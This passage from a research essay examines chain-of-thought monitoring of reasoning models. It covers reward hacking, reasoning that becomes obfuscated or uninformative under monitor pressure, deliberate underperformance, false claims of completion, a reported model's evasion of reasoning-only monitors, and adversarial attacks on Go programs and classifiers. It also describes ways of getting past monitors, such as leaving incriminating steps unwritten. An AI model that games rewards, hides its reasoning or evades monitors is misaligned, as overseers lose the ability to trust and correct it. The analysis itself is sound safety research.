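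Baker and colleagues compared the two policies with this screening in place. Early in training, the penalized policy produced more honest solutions than the unpenalized one and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, the share of its accepted solutions that cheated began to rise quickly, while the unpenalized policy's share stayed low. By the middle of training, the unpenalized policy often failed to get any of its 32 attempts accepted. If the attempts were independent, a policy that the monitor flags 98% of the time would fail all 32 about half the time. These failures are inconvenient, but they show the developer that something is wrong.

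If developers could see when this early benefit ends, they could stop there and keep the gain. Baker and colleagues could see it only because they chose tasks where a program could check for cheating, and they doubt developers will have such a check for more complicated work.

### Unfaithful and illegible reasoning

Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a trace can fail a monitor. Suppose the monitor is used to determine a property v of the policy's output, such as whether it cheats.

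- A trace is faithful with respect to v if it contains all the information relevant to predicting v. If that information is absent, no monitor can recover it from the trace.
- A trace is legible to a particular monitor if that monitor can use the information. A faithful trace in French is illegible to a monitor that reads only English.

This sense of faithfulness is narrower than the usual one. A trace can omit most of the model's reasoning and still be faithful with respect to cheating. The trace also doesn't have to cause the output. If the model's internal computation arrives at a hack and the model then describes it in the trace, the description is just as useful to a monitor.

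The paper illustrates this with a model choosing between two job applicants, Sally and Tim. The model rates Sally as better qualified but recommends Tim because of a bias against women, and a monitor tries to tell whether the decision was sexist. If the trace states the bias in French, the monitor needs a translator, but a translator won't help if the trace only praises Tim's experience and never mentions the bias.

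A trace might also make the monitor more likely to give the wrong answer. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues reserve the word "obfuscating" for this case, and note that a monitor reading such traces would do worse than chance. A developer who discovers that a monitor is reliably wrong can reverse its verdicts and do better than chance, but reversing them doesn't help when the evidence is missing, because the monitor is then at chance. By this test, the probe that came to score harmful answers below safe ones after long training was making an error, because its scores still carried information.

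Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, state the limit mathematically. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and Y the property that the monitor is looking for. Let δ be the gain in accuracy that the best possible reader gets from seeing the trace as well as the prompt. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information, or how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for a reader who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, the trace can't help anyone. Otherwise the bound can be quite loose. In batch B, assuming the prompts give nothing away, the mutual information is about 0.07 nats. The bound then allows a gain of up to 37 percentage points, although the real gain is only 4.

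A real monitor may do worse than the best reader for two further reasons. It may fail to work out from the trace what the policy is going to do. Anwar and colleagues call this the information gap, a slightly misleading name because the information is in the trace and the monitor can't interpret it. Or the monitor may understand what the policy will do but misjudge whether it counts as cheating, which they call elicitation error. GPT-4o's two printed misses look like elicitation errors. Anwar and colleagues expect such errors to be the main problem with current models, which are not very good at encoding hidden messages in their reasoning.

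A monitor may miss cheating because the evidence is absent, because it can't read the evidence, or because it reads the evidence and draws the wrong conclusion. A better detector can fix only the last two problems.

### Losing evidence without a penalty on reasoning

Training can also make traces less informative when the reward isn't based on them. Anwar and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters in three environments with flawed rewards, and used another 7-billion-parameter model to read the prompt and the reasoning.

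- In the coding environment, the policy saw two tests and earned full reward for passing them, even with a program that worked only on those tests. A third, hidden test detected this.
- In the mathematics environment, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In the formalization environment, the policy had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward checked only that the translation followed Lean's rules, so a trivial statement with no relation to the original earned full reward.

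With only this task reward, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in the mathematics and formalization environments. The traces looked like real attempts, with correct intermediate steps, but the final outputs exploited the flaw. When the researchers also rewarded the policy for passing the monitor, accuracy fell further in all three environments. In the coding environment, the policy cheated less for about the first 400 steps, then cheated more again as its traces stopped revealing the cheating.

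One reason may be that these hacks need little reasoning. A policy that can always answer with a negative number doesn't need to calculate anything, and a reward that depends only on the answer gives it no incentive to mention the trick. The monitor loses its evidence as a side effect. The policy is still exploiting an imperfect detector, but that detector is the checker that accepts negative numbers, not the monitor.

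The researchers also estimated how much each trace revealed about the output. For each of 16 attempts at a prompt, they compared the probability the policy assigned to that attempt's output given its own trace with the average probability it assigned to the same output given each of the 16 traces. Because the policy itself computes these probabilities, information in a private code would still count. In the mathematics and formalization environments, the estimate fell under the task reward alone, and in all three environments it fell further under pressure from the monitor. This suggests that the traces had lost information and had not just become harder for outsiders to read.

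However, if a policy gives nearly the same output on every attempt, a trace has little left to predict, so the estimate will be low even if every trace describes the hack. This could explain some of the fall in the mathematics environment. In the formalization environment, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy were only weakly related.

Another comparison suggests that the problem was in the traces. Anwar and colleagues trained other policies with an additional reward for traces that predict the output. The same monitor then stayed accurate in the coding and mathematics environments, even though the policies were still rewarded for passing it. Since the monitor was the same, the improvement must have come from what the policies wrote or did. These policies also cheated much less, which may explain some of the improvement.

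An independent judge rated the traces from 0 to 4 on both legibility (how easily a person could follow them) and coverage (how completely they set out the reasoning behind the answer). Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, so the traces hadn't turned into gibberish. The average coverage scores were as follows.

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
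| Task and passing the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, passing the monitor and predictive traces | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Pressure from the monitor raised coverage in the coding and mathematics environments but lowered the monitor's accuracy, so a trace can look more complete while revealing less about cheating. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which introduced these ratings, warns that they don't test whether a model's reasoning matches its final output, and says a separate evaluation is needed for cases where a model plans a safe response but produces a harmful one. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines "explicit" reward hacking as cheating that a reader can see in the reasoning, and "implicit" reward hacking as cheating behind a plausible trace. It looks for implicit hacking by measuring reasoning effort.

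A reward for better outputs can also affect reasoning more directly. In the earlier experiments with leaked hints, the reasoning became obfuscated even when the penalty applied only to the summary that followed it. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that such spillover harms monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading in OpenAI's training runs.

However, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) tracked two large OpenAI training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. On average, monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through the Codex run. Monitorability mostly followed the length of the reasoning. The three flawed environments may show the effect more strongly than normal training would, because they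 gave the small models an easy hack that required no reasoning, and two of them encouraged it with hints or examples.

### Evidence outside the trace

The evidence in OpenAI's penalty experiment was arguably never lost. The researchers hid the model's actions from the monitor to study reasoning alone, and OpenAI says such simple hacks were possible only because the actions were hidden. The edit to the test is visible in the printed example, and the researchers measured cheating from the code. Cheating that can't be detected from the reasoning traces alone may therefore be easy to detect from the whole run.

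In practice, monitors often read the reasoning as well as the actions and final answer. Guan and colleagues compared monitors that saw only the actions and final answer, only the reasoning, or both, across a broad set of evaluations. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions and final answer, and those that saw both generally did best.

Showing the monitor the actions as well can turn missing evidence back into a problem of detector error, but that problem can still be hard. OpenAI gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of code. The code contains all the evidence, yet a person or model may still miss the bug. This is a little like an adversarial image, in that a good enough reader could get it right, but a careful person can judge the image at a glance and can't do that with the code.

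A monitor that sees more material also has more chances to make mistakes. Guan and colleagues report a small number of cases in OpenAI's training runs where the monitor was fooled by text in the final response that seemed likely to have been designed to fool a reward model. An error in one detector apparently carried over to another, as in the image research. Guan and colleagues suggest studying whether monitors that see different parts of a run make different mistakes, so that developers could combine them.

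For some properties, the actions can't supply what the trace leaves out. Suppose a prompt leaks a hint about a multiple-choice question with four options, and the monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the answer. Guan and colleagues describe a model that guesses at random without the hint, and so picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option

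0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%

of the time. Of the runs that end in the hinted option, 0.80/0.85, or 94%, were due to the hint. The other 6% were lucky guesses that look the same from outside. Even researchers who run the model with and without the hint can't label individual runs. The difference between 85% and 25% tells them only that the hint was responsible for at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the runs that chose the hinted option. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, neither the answer nor a second reader can show what happened in a given run.

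Developers can also give a monitor more evidence. Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions about their actions and gave the monitor the reasoning the models wrote in reply. This improved monitorability substantially in many of their environments, although they call the finding preliminary. A model can therefore sometimes supply information that its original trace lacked. But the new reasoning comes from the same policy, so a developer who trained on the monitor's verdicts about it could presumably lose that evidence too.

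### Reward models that can't see everything

The contrast with reward models is also less clear than the example of Reddit summaries suggests. A labeler can check a summary against the post, but people who judge other kinds of work often see only part of what happened. For example, supervisors thought that a robotic claw had grasped a ball, but even a more careful look at the camera image might not have shown them whether it had.

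*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models human evaluators who see only part of what a policy does and judge it by what they believe happened. It proves that under certain conditions, RLHF will produce policies that make their performance look better than it is, go to unnecessary lengths to make a good impression, or both. In the first case, the evaluators may be reasoning sensibly but overrate the policy because they can't see everything it did.

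Lang and colleagues show that telling the learning algorithm what the evaluators can and can't observe is sometimes enough to recover what the evaluators want, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains that no amount of the same kind of feedback can remove. A reward model trained on that feedback has the same problem as the reader of batch B.

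Whether a failure is detector error or missing evidence therefore depends on whether the detector's input is enough to answer the question, not on whether the case involves images, reward models or monitors. A post and its summary are largely enough to judge whether the summary is good, and a program with its edits is enough to tell whether the policy changed a test. But a camera image may not show whether a claw is holding a ball, and a chain of thought may not reveal what the policy did next. Of the three, monitors of reasoning are the most vulnerable to missing evidence, because the policy writes the evidence and training can change how much of it there is.

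### Telling absent evidence from unread evidence

If one monitor can't predict cheating from a set of traces but another can, the evidence was there and the first monitor failed to use it. But if every monitor fails, Baker and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the evidence is absent, because a better monitor might still find it.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that three reasoning models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. These passages might help the model reach its answer in a form people can't follow, or they might be noise. Legibility ratings don't distinguish between these possibilities, and human readers can only establish a lower bound on how much is readable.

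A developer could use a copy of the policy as the monitor. Anwar and colleagues argue that a monitor that predicts outputs exactly as the policy does has no information gap, although it may still misjudge whether an output counts as cheating. They think this explains an earlier finding that the best monitor for a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning was the model itself. Baker and colleagues note that the developer would have to rule out collusion between the two copies.

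Overall scores don't help much in distinguishing a faulty detector from missing evidence. Guan and colleagues measure monitorability by multiplying the share of cheating runs that a monitor flags by the share of honest runs that it clears. Random guessing scores 0.25. In batch B, a reader who flags the 40 explicit traces and a random 37.5% of the rest scores 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.31, the highest expected score possible. A careless reader of batch A who catches 31% of the cheats and raises no false alarms gets the same score, even though the evidence is all in the traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes tracking five separate conditions for successful monitoring. It acknowledges that a single failure can affect several indicators and that the precise cause may remain unclear, though a developer would still benefit from knowing that monitorability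 had fallen.

A monitorability score can also stay about the same while some evidence disappears. Redwood Research imagines a policy that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the traces a grader sees, and loses reward each time. The policy might learn to stop mentioning those goals without otherwise changing its reasoning. The score would barely move, and monitors might still catch harmful actions, but researchers would have lost a rare sign that the model was misaligned. Redwood Research puts the chance that OpenAI's accidental grading suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

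Guan and colleagues tested whether their evaluations could detect obfuscation by deliberately inducing it. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, mainly because the reasoning became much shorter. Later, some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". The researchers think a hidden code is unlikely but can't entirely rule it out. They penalized another model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Only one of 13 evaluations showed a drop, and it was small, perhaps because those topics seldom came up during training.

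### Which results are which

We can sort the published results by where a better detector could have found the evidence, though some of the answers are less certain than others.

| Result | What the monitor read | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread hacks missed by GPT-4o in Baker and colleagues' monitoring of a frontier model | Actions, with or without reasoning | Detector error, since a text search found the hacks |
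| Cheating after the same researchers put a monitor in the reward | Reasoning only | Mostly lost evidence, still present in the actions |
| Cheating under the task reward alone in Anwar and colleagues' mathematics and formalization environments | Prompt and reasoning | Probably lost evidence |
| Reasoning rewarded for being uninformative by Guan and colleagues | Several combinations of reasoning and actions | Mostly lost evidence from the reasoning |
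| Leaked hints that small Qwen models used without mentioning them | Reasoning | Probably lost evidence |
| Hacks by Wong and colleagues' coding policy, which wrote no chain of thought | Answers | Detector error by the judge, since the answers contained the hacks |
| Undetected lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment | Activations of the original model | Detector error, since the replies contained the lies |
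| The failing probes in Fel and colleagues' Countdown experiment | Activations | Detector error, since new probes worked |

In one of Guan and colleagues' evaluations, there may have been little evidence to begin with. The evaluation gives models tasks that they can't complete because information is missing or a tool is broken, and checks whether they admit it. Falsely claiming to have finished takes almost no planning, and the researchers found traces that really didn't reveal the lie. Baker and colleagues found that reasoning monitors were less effective against simple hacks, such as formatting or phrases that fool a reward model, than against hacks that need deliberate planning.

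OpenAI's penalty experiment is the hardest result to classify. Baker and colleagues describe the traces as fairly reasonable attempts to find a bug, which suggests that the evidence was missing from them. But the printed trace ends by proposing a fix to the program "or test adapted to behavior", and the policy then disabled the test's check. A stricter monitor might have flagged that phrase, but it might also have flagged honest runs in which the policy considered changing a test and decided against it.

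Researchers could partly separate detector error from missing evidence by training a new monitor on labelled traces from after the penalty was applied, then comparing it with the old one at the same false-alarm rate. If the old monitor's recall had fallen from 98% to 2% and the new monitor's recall was 30%, at least 28 of the 96 lost percentage points would be due to detector error. The other 68 would be due to missing evidence or to evidence that the new monitor also failed to detect.

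## How much the optimizer's ability matters

Some process had to find the behaviour that gets past a monitor, whether the monitor evaluates its evidence incorrectly or never receives it. The ability of that process can mean three things.

- Effort is the number of trials or gradient steps the search gets.
- Reach is the range of outputs it can produce.
- Foresight is whether the optimizer can represent the detector, predict its verdict and plan around it.

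A gradient attack on an image can change every pixel and take as many steps as the attacker chooses to run, but it doesn't plan ahead, because each step only follows the slope of the score. A capable reasoning model may have similarly broad control over what it changes, make many attempts, and also plan ahead.

One kind of ability can partly replace another. Suppose that one in 10 million of a policy's answers would get past a monitor. Each coding run by Wong and colleagues scored 102,400 answers, so a run of that length would have about a 1% chance of producing one that gets past. If a policy with more reach writes such answers once in 10,000 attempts, the run would produce about ten, and training could then make them more common. A policy with foresight might write one on its first attempt, before the monitor has scored any of its answers. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly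 affected overoptimization, but their finding doesn't cover this last case, because they didn't expect their policies to use adversarial strategies.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Research on the board game Go shows how little general ability an optimizer may need. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to estimate its chance of winning from any position. That network is a detector whose true target is who will win.

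Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program against frozen copies of the Go program KataGo, having it learn only from its own moves. This took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The program then won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players.

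The adversary is weak enough at Go that human amateurs can beat it, but it defeats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo lost less often when it searched further ahead, but even when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

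This attacker used plenty of effort, about 2,200 GPU-days, and had the same reach as any other player, since it could only make legal moves. Its foresight is harder to judge. The researchers gave it a model of the detector by letting it run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. But searching further ahead, beyond about 600 steps per move, didn't help and may have hurt. Its poor results against the two other Go programs mentioned earlier may mean that it predicted their moves wrongly or that their weaknesses differ from KataGo's.

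An optimizer therefore doesn't have to be more capable than the detector it defeats, as long as it is good at finding one particular flaw. The experiment is weaker evidence about optimizers that know nothing about the detector. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Attempts to repair Go programs

The first repair came during the same research. An earlier attacker, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, had exploited a flaw in how KataGo decided when to end the game. A simple rule stopped that attacker completely, so the researchers trained a new one against the repaired program and found the attack on rings.

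In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, however, the attacker won 47% of games against a repaired version of KataGo at a superhuman setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own training on ring positions. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training the program on each new attack. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program.

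| Defended program | Positions it examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack on the December 2023 version took 6% as much compute as the program's training and used a new trick that didn't involve rings. The other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to defend against one often failed against the next.

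The defences did make attacks take more effort. A separate attacker, trained from an early starting point against the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. In this case, the attacker's effort could not overcome a moderate increase in the defender's search.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and lowered the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games by the original attacker. Since Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack is easy to defend against, the improvement might not hold against a newly trained one.

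### What a model can do without writing it down

The Go results give little reason to expect monitors to be safe from weak policies. They don't show whether stronger reasoning models are harder to monitor. Wong and colleagues found that stronger judges were generally more robust, and GPT-4o could monitor a policy that was better at programming than it was, so the monitor's ability matters too.

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring depends on whether a model needs its chain of thought. A monitor can see how the model reached an answer if the model had to write out its reasoning to get there, they argued, but text the model didn't need may only rationalize the answer afterwards. On this account, a more able model could become harder to monitor even if it never tried to evade anyone, just because it can do more without writing.

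*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments with demonstrably necessary reasoning found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability, then presents exceptions. In one task, a model had to make a difficult medical diagnosis from symptoms, laboratory values and personal characteristics. The chain of thought counted as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

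They tested whether a piece of information influenced the answer by comparing cases with and without it, using the same calculation that Guan and colleagues use for leaked hints. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and one clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence. Four Qwen and Gemma models showed similar failures.

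Bürger and colleagues attribute the difference to which parts of a task require written reasoning. A model might need a chain of thought to diagnose a patient, because it has to write out unit conversions first, but take the patient's age into account in a single internal step that needs no writing. They expect monitoring for a property to become reliable when the model needs a long enough run of steps devoted mainly to handling that property. They make exceptions for models trained directly against a monitor, models with strong control over their reasoning, and reasoning that people can't read.

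### Control over the reasoning text

A model that needs to write out its reasoning might still be able to choose the wording. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, in collaboration with OpenAI, March 2026) measured this ability by giving models harmless instructions about the form or vocabulary of their reasoning. The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Many models stated in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instructions, but still did not follow them.

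Models' control over their chains of thought rose with some kinds of ability and fell with others. Larger models had somewhat more control, though the gain tapered off. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced control, which fell more than tenfold over training in one small model. Chen and colleagues also found less control on harder problems. Telling models about a monitor raised control slightly, and results were broadly similar when models had an incentive to evade it instead of a direct instruction. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters.

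These tests measure obedience to harmless instructions, which may be easier or harder than keeping a harmful aim out of the text. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and warns that low control doesn't guarantee monitorability, which direct training pressure could still damage. A policy under such pressure doesn't need to be able to control its text on request, because training selects which text it produces. The cause of the low scores was also unknown, so there was no strong reason to expect them to last.

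### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that the new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detailed results, including separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The first row below uses figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from the same month.

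| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Control of reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control of reasoning, UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on competition mathematics with no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance caught by a reasoning-only monitor, after an instruction to evade it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

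A model's time horizon is how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time. UK AISI warns that Astra's figure may be inflated if similar problems were in its training data. The control scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.4's 0.3%, which came from longer reasoning.

Most of the evidence about evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade a monitor, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* makes a similar distinction between default monitorability and robustness against deliberate evasion. Its 2025 tests found high default monitorability in several frontier models. But Astra's default monitorability has also declined. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that even monitors with access to the full record did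 significantly worse with Astra than with Sol across most output lengths.

Access to actions still helped a great deal in some tests. In one set of sabotage tasks, a sensitive monitor that read both reasoning and actions caught almost every successful attempt. Deliberate underperformance was harder to detect. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of it from either model, even when the models weren't told to evade monitoring. Because the monitoring failed on both models, Astra's greater ability can't explain the failure.

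OpenAI also gave the models mathematical side tasks that require long written reasoning. Neither model could complete them without a monitor noticing, which fits Emmons and colleagues' argument. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model could write down useful but innocent parts of a task and leave the incriminating part unwritten, as a revolutionary might keep train times in a notebook that the police will read. The mathematical tasks don't test this possibility, because the monitor was looking for the same reasoning that the model had to write. The distinction is much like the one between needing text to make a diagnosis and needing it to take account of the patient's age.

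The cause of the decline is uncertain. The commentary quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers behind the March study, who attributes it to a jump in intelligence and not to direct pressure on the chain of thought or to architecture. According to the commentary, the drop is too large for that explanation alone. It also notes that reinforcement learning had reduced control in the March study, and that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more thinking without writing. OpenAI believes the technique has had little effect so far. Several experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further. Astra differs from Sol in too many ways for one comparison to isolate the effect of ability.

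### Evasion with and without a plan

In the earlier experiments on obfuscation, the policy learned from the monitor's verdicts. A model that knows monitors exist, and roughly what they look for, might keep something out of its reasoning without having received a verdict, so leaving the monitor out of training would not prevent this. Such a model could also adapt to an unfamiliar monitor, or behave differently in tests and in use. The argument for treating planned evasion as a different kind of failure rests on these possibilities, because an image attack can't be tailored to a classifier that nobody has queried or imitated.

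OpenAI tested part of this by asking Astra to be less monitorable during a monitorability evaluation. The monitor caught fewer hacks than when the researchers asked Astra to be more monitorable, though that request didn't raise detection above its usual level. If a model made itself less monitorable during evaluations without being asked, developers could misjudge how well their monitors work.

Gradient descent can also produce evasion without any plan. Suppose a policy mentions its cheating in 98% of the traces where it cheats, and a monitor penalizes the traces that mention it. If each training step multiplies the odds that a cheating trace omits the mention by 1.1, those odds rise from 1:49 to 49:1 in about 82 steps. The policy then mentions its cheating in only 2% of the traces where it cheats, but it may have no representation of a monitor, because training has only reinforced the habits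 that were rewarded.

A model doesn't need a plan to respond to being watched, either. It could learn from human writing that people reveal less when watched, or training could penalize certain statements in contexts that mention monitoring. In both cases, the mention of a monitor would trigger a habit. According to the commentary on Astra, training data may now include many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. If a model does plan, training produced the planning too. The practical disagreement is over how the trained model will behave in new conditions.

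### What would distinguish them

Researchers could describe an unfamiliar monitor to a model and check whether the model leaves out what that monitor is said to look for. Suppose the model's reasoning on some harmless task normally mentions topic A in 90% of traces, and topic B equally often. In some runs, researchers tell the model that a monitor is looking for A, and in others that it is looking for B. If the model just wrote less when observed, mentions of both topics would fall about equally in every run. If mentions of each topic fell to 20% only when the model was warned about that topic, the model would have to be using the description.

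This would be good evidence of planning only if the researchers knew that training had never rewarded those particular omissions. A selective response at the first encounter would favour planning, but one that emerged over thousands of scored attempts is what we would expect from selection alone. Even a selective first response wouldn't establish an aim to deceive, since the model might treat the description as an implied request.

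The published results on Astra don't settle the question. In one test, researchers told Astra to attack a planted target, and a reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack. When they also mentioned a monitor, without telling Astra to evade it, the reasoning-only monitor caught a substantially smaller share, and Astra wrote less. In the test of deliberate underperformance on multiple-choice questions, however, mentioning the monitor made no clear difference. In some tests, Astra also evaded reasoning-only monitors more easily at low reasoning effort. This counts against the idea that evasion depends on long written planning, but a model that reasons more briefly also has fewer chances to reveal itself, and one that can do more without writing may not need to write a plan.

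*Astra is hard to monitor* overstates its results when it treats the model's shorter reasoning during misbehaviour as strong evidence of *mens rea*, or consciousness of guilt. The model could simply have learned to reason less when a forbidden task appears alongside a mention of monitoring, and the researchers had told it to carry out the attack. The medical models left the patient's sex out of their reasoning although nobody had trained them against a monitor or asked them to hide anything. An omission from a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of intent unless something else, such as a selective response to an unfamiliar monitor, rules out the simpler explanations.

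Planned evasion would still partly resemble image attacks that transfer from one network to another. A model planning around an unfamiliar monitor would rely on its own idea of how monitors judge, much as the image attacker relies on a substitute network, and would succeed only to the extent that the real monitor had the weaknesses the model expected. The image attacker has to obtain a substitute, but a language model that has been trained on enough text about monitoring may already have a rough one.

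## Which defences carry over from one case to another

If the three failures share a cause, a defence that helps with one should help with the others, or fail there for the same reason. Retraining a detector on errors a search has found tests this better than stopping the search early, because retraining should help only if the errors follow patterns a detector can learn.

### Testing with an optimizer that adapts

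In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls that people wrote hundreds or even thousands of papers on defending image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and David Wagner tested ten proposed methods for recognizing altered images so that a classifier could reject them. They designed attacks that took the detection methods into account, and defeated all ten.

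Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a related problem a year later in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven of the nine defences they examined from a leading machine-learning conference relied on disrupting the gradients that attacks usually follow. The classifiers still made errors, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. New attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. "Obfuscated" in the title refers to gradients, not to a policy's reasoning.

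Fixed tests can also lead developers to think a reward model is robust when it isn't. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* tried two attacks from earlier research on text classifiers. One swaps words for synonyms, and the other rewrites an answer in another style, such as biblical prose. An attack counted as a strict success if the reward model scored the answer above average but the gold model rated it among the very worst. By this standard neither attack ever succeeded, but a policy trained against the reward model succeeded on every test prompt.

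The same is true of monitors. The ones in Baker et al. and Wong et al. did much worse once their verdicts affected the reward.

Adaptive evaluation carries over to all three cases. This supports the claim that people who build monitors can learn from image research, but it is weaker evidence for a common cause, because unrelated systems can need the same kind of test. For example, a tax office that tests a new rule only on last year's returns will miss the ways taxpayers adapt to the rule.

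The test is also harder to run on a monitor. Anyone with a copy of an image classifier can attack it directly and check the result by looking at the image. To test a reasoning monitor, researchers have to train a policy against it, preferably one that nobody plans to deploy, and measure cheating in a separate way. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability evaluations so other developers can track monitorability over time and stress-test new training methods. These evaluations can detect that a policy has changed, but they don't include a search for ways past the monitor.

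### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Florian Tramèr, 2022) proves that the difference in difficulty between detecting an altered image and classifying it correctly is smaller than it seems. Detection seems easier because a detector can reject an image without classifying it.

Suppose a system responds to each image with either a label or a rejection. It is robust at distance ε if it labels every ordinary image x correctly and, for any image within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects it. Tramèr showed how to turn such a robust system into a slower one that never rejects and is still correct after an attacker has changed an image by up to ε/2.

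1. Take the image z that the attacker supplies. It lies within ε/2 of some ordinary image x.
2. Search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the original system doesn't reject. At least one exists, because x itself is in that range.
3. Return the original system's label for the image found. This image is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so the image is within ε of x. The original system either rejects such an image or labels it correctly. It didn't reject this one, so the label is correct.

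The search in step 2 would take far too long for the resulting classifier to be practical, but the proof is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector catches almost all alterations of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, the proof implies that a classifier could withstand alterations of up to 4 levels almost as well. Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors. For 11 of them, the implied classifier would have been far more robust than any that researchers knew how to build, which is a good reason to doubt the original tests.

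The proof extends beyond images to any setting with a measure of distance in which two steps never take you further than the sum of their lengths, provided the correct judgement stays the same within that distance. For text, the distance could be the number of small rewordings that separate two answers, as long as each rewording preserves the meaning and can be undone. If a system could either judge an answer correctly or reject it after up to ten rewordings, then a slower system could always judge it correctly after up to five.

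But this only covers an optimizer that starts with an ordinary answer and rewords it. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found isn't a rewording of anything sensible, and a policy in training can move to an entirely different answer. KL divergence doesn't cover these cases either, because it compares policies rather than individual answers, and because the divergence over two steps can be larger than the sum of the divergences for each step. Shifting a normal distribution by one standard deviation produces a divergence of 0.5 nats, so two such shifts sum to 1 nat, but the divergence between the first distribution and the last is 2 nats.

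With obfuscation, the reduction can fail even earlier. In batch B, the example of 1,000 traces in which most of the cheating left no sign, many cheating traces looked exactly like honest ones. The distance between them is zero however we measure it, but their correct labels differ, so no monitor of those traces can meet the proof's first condition.

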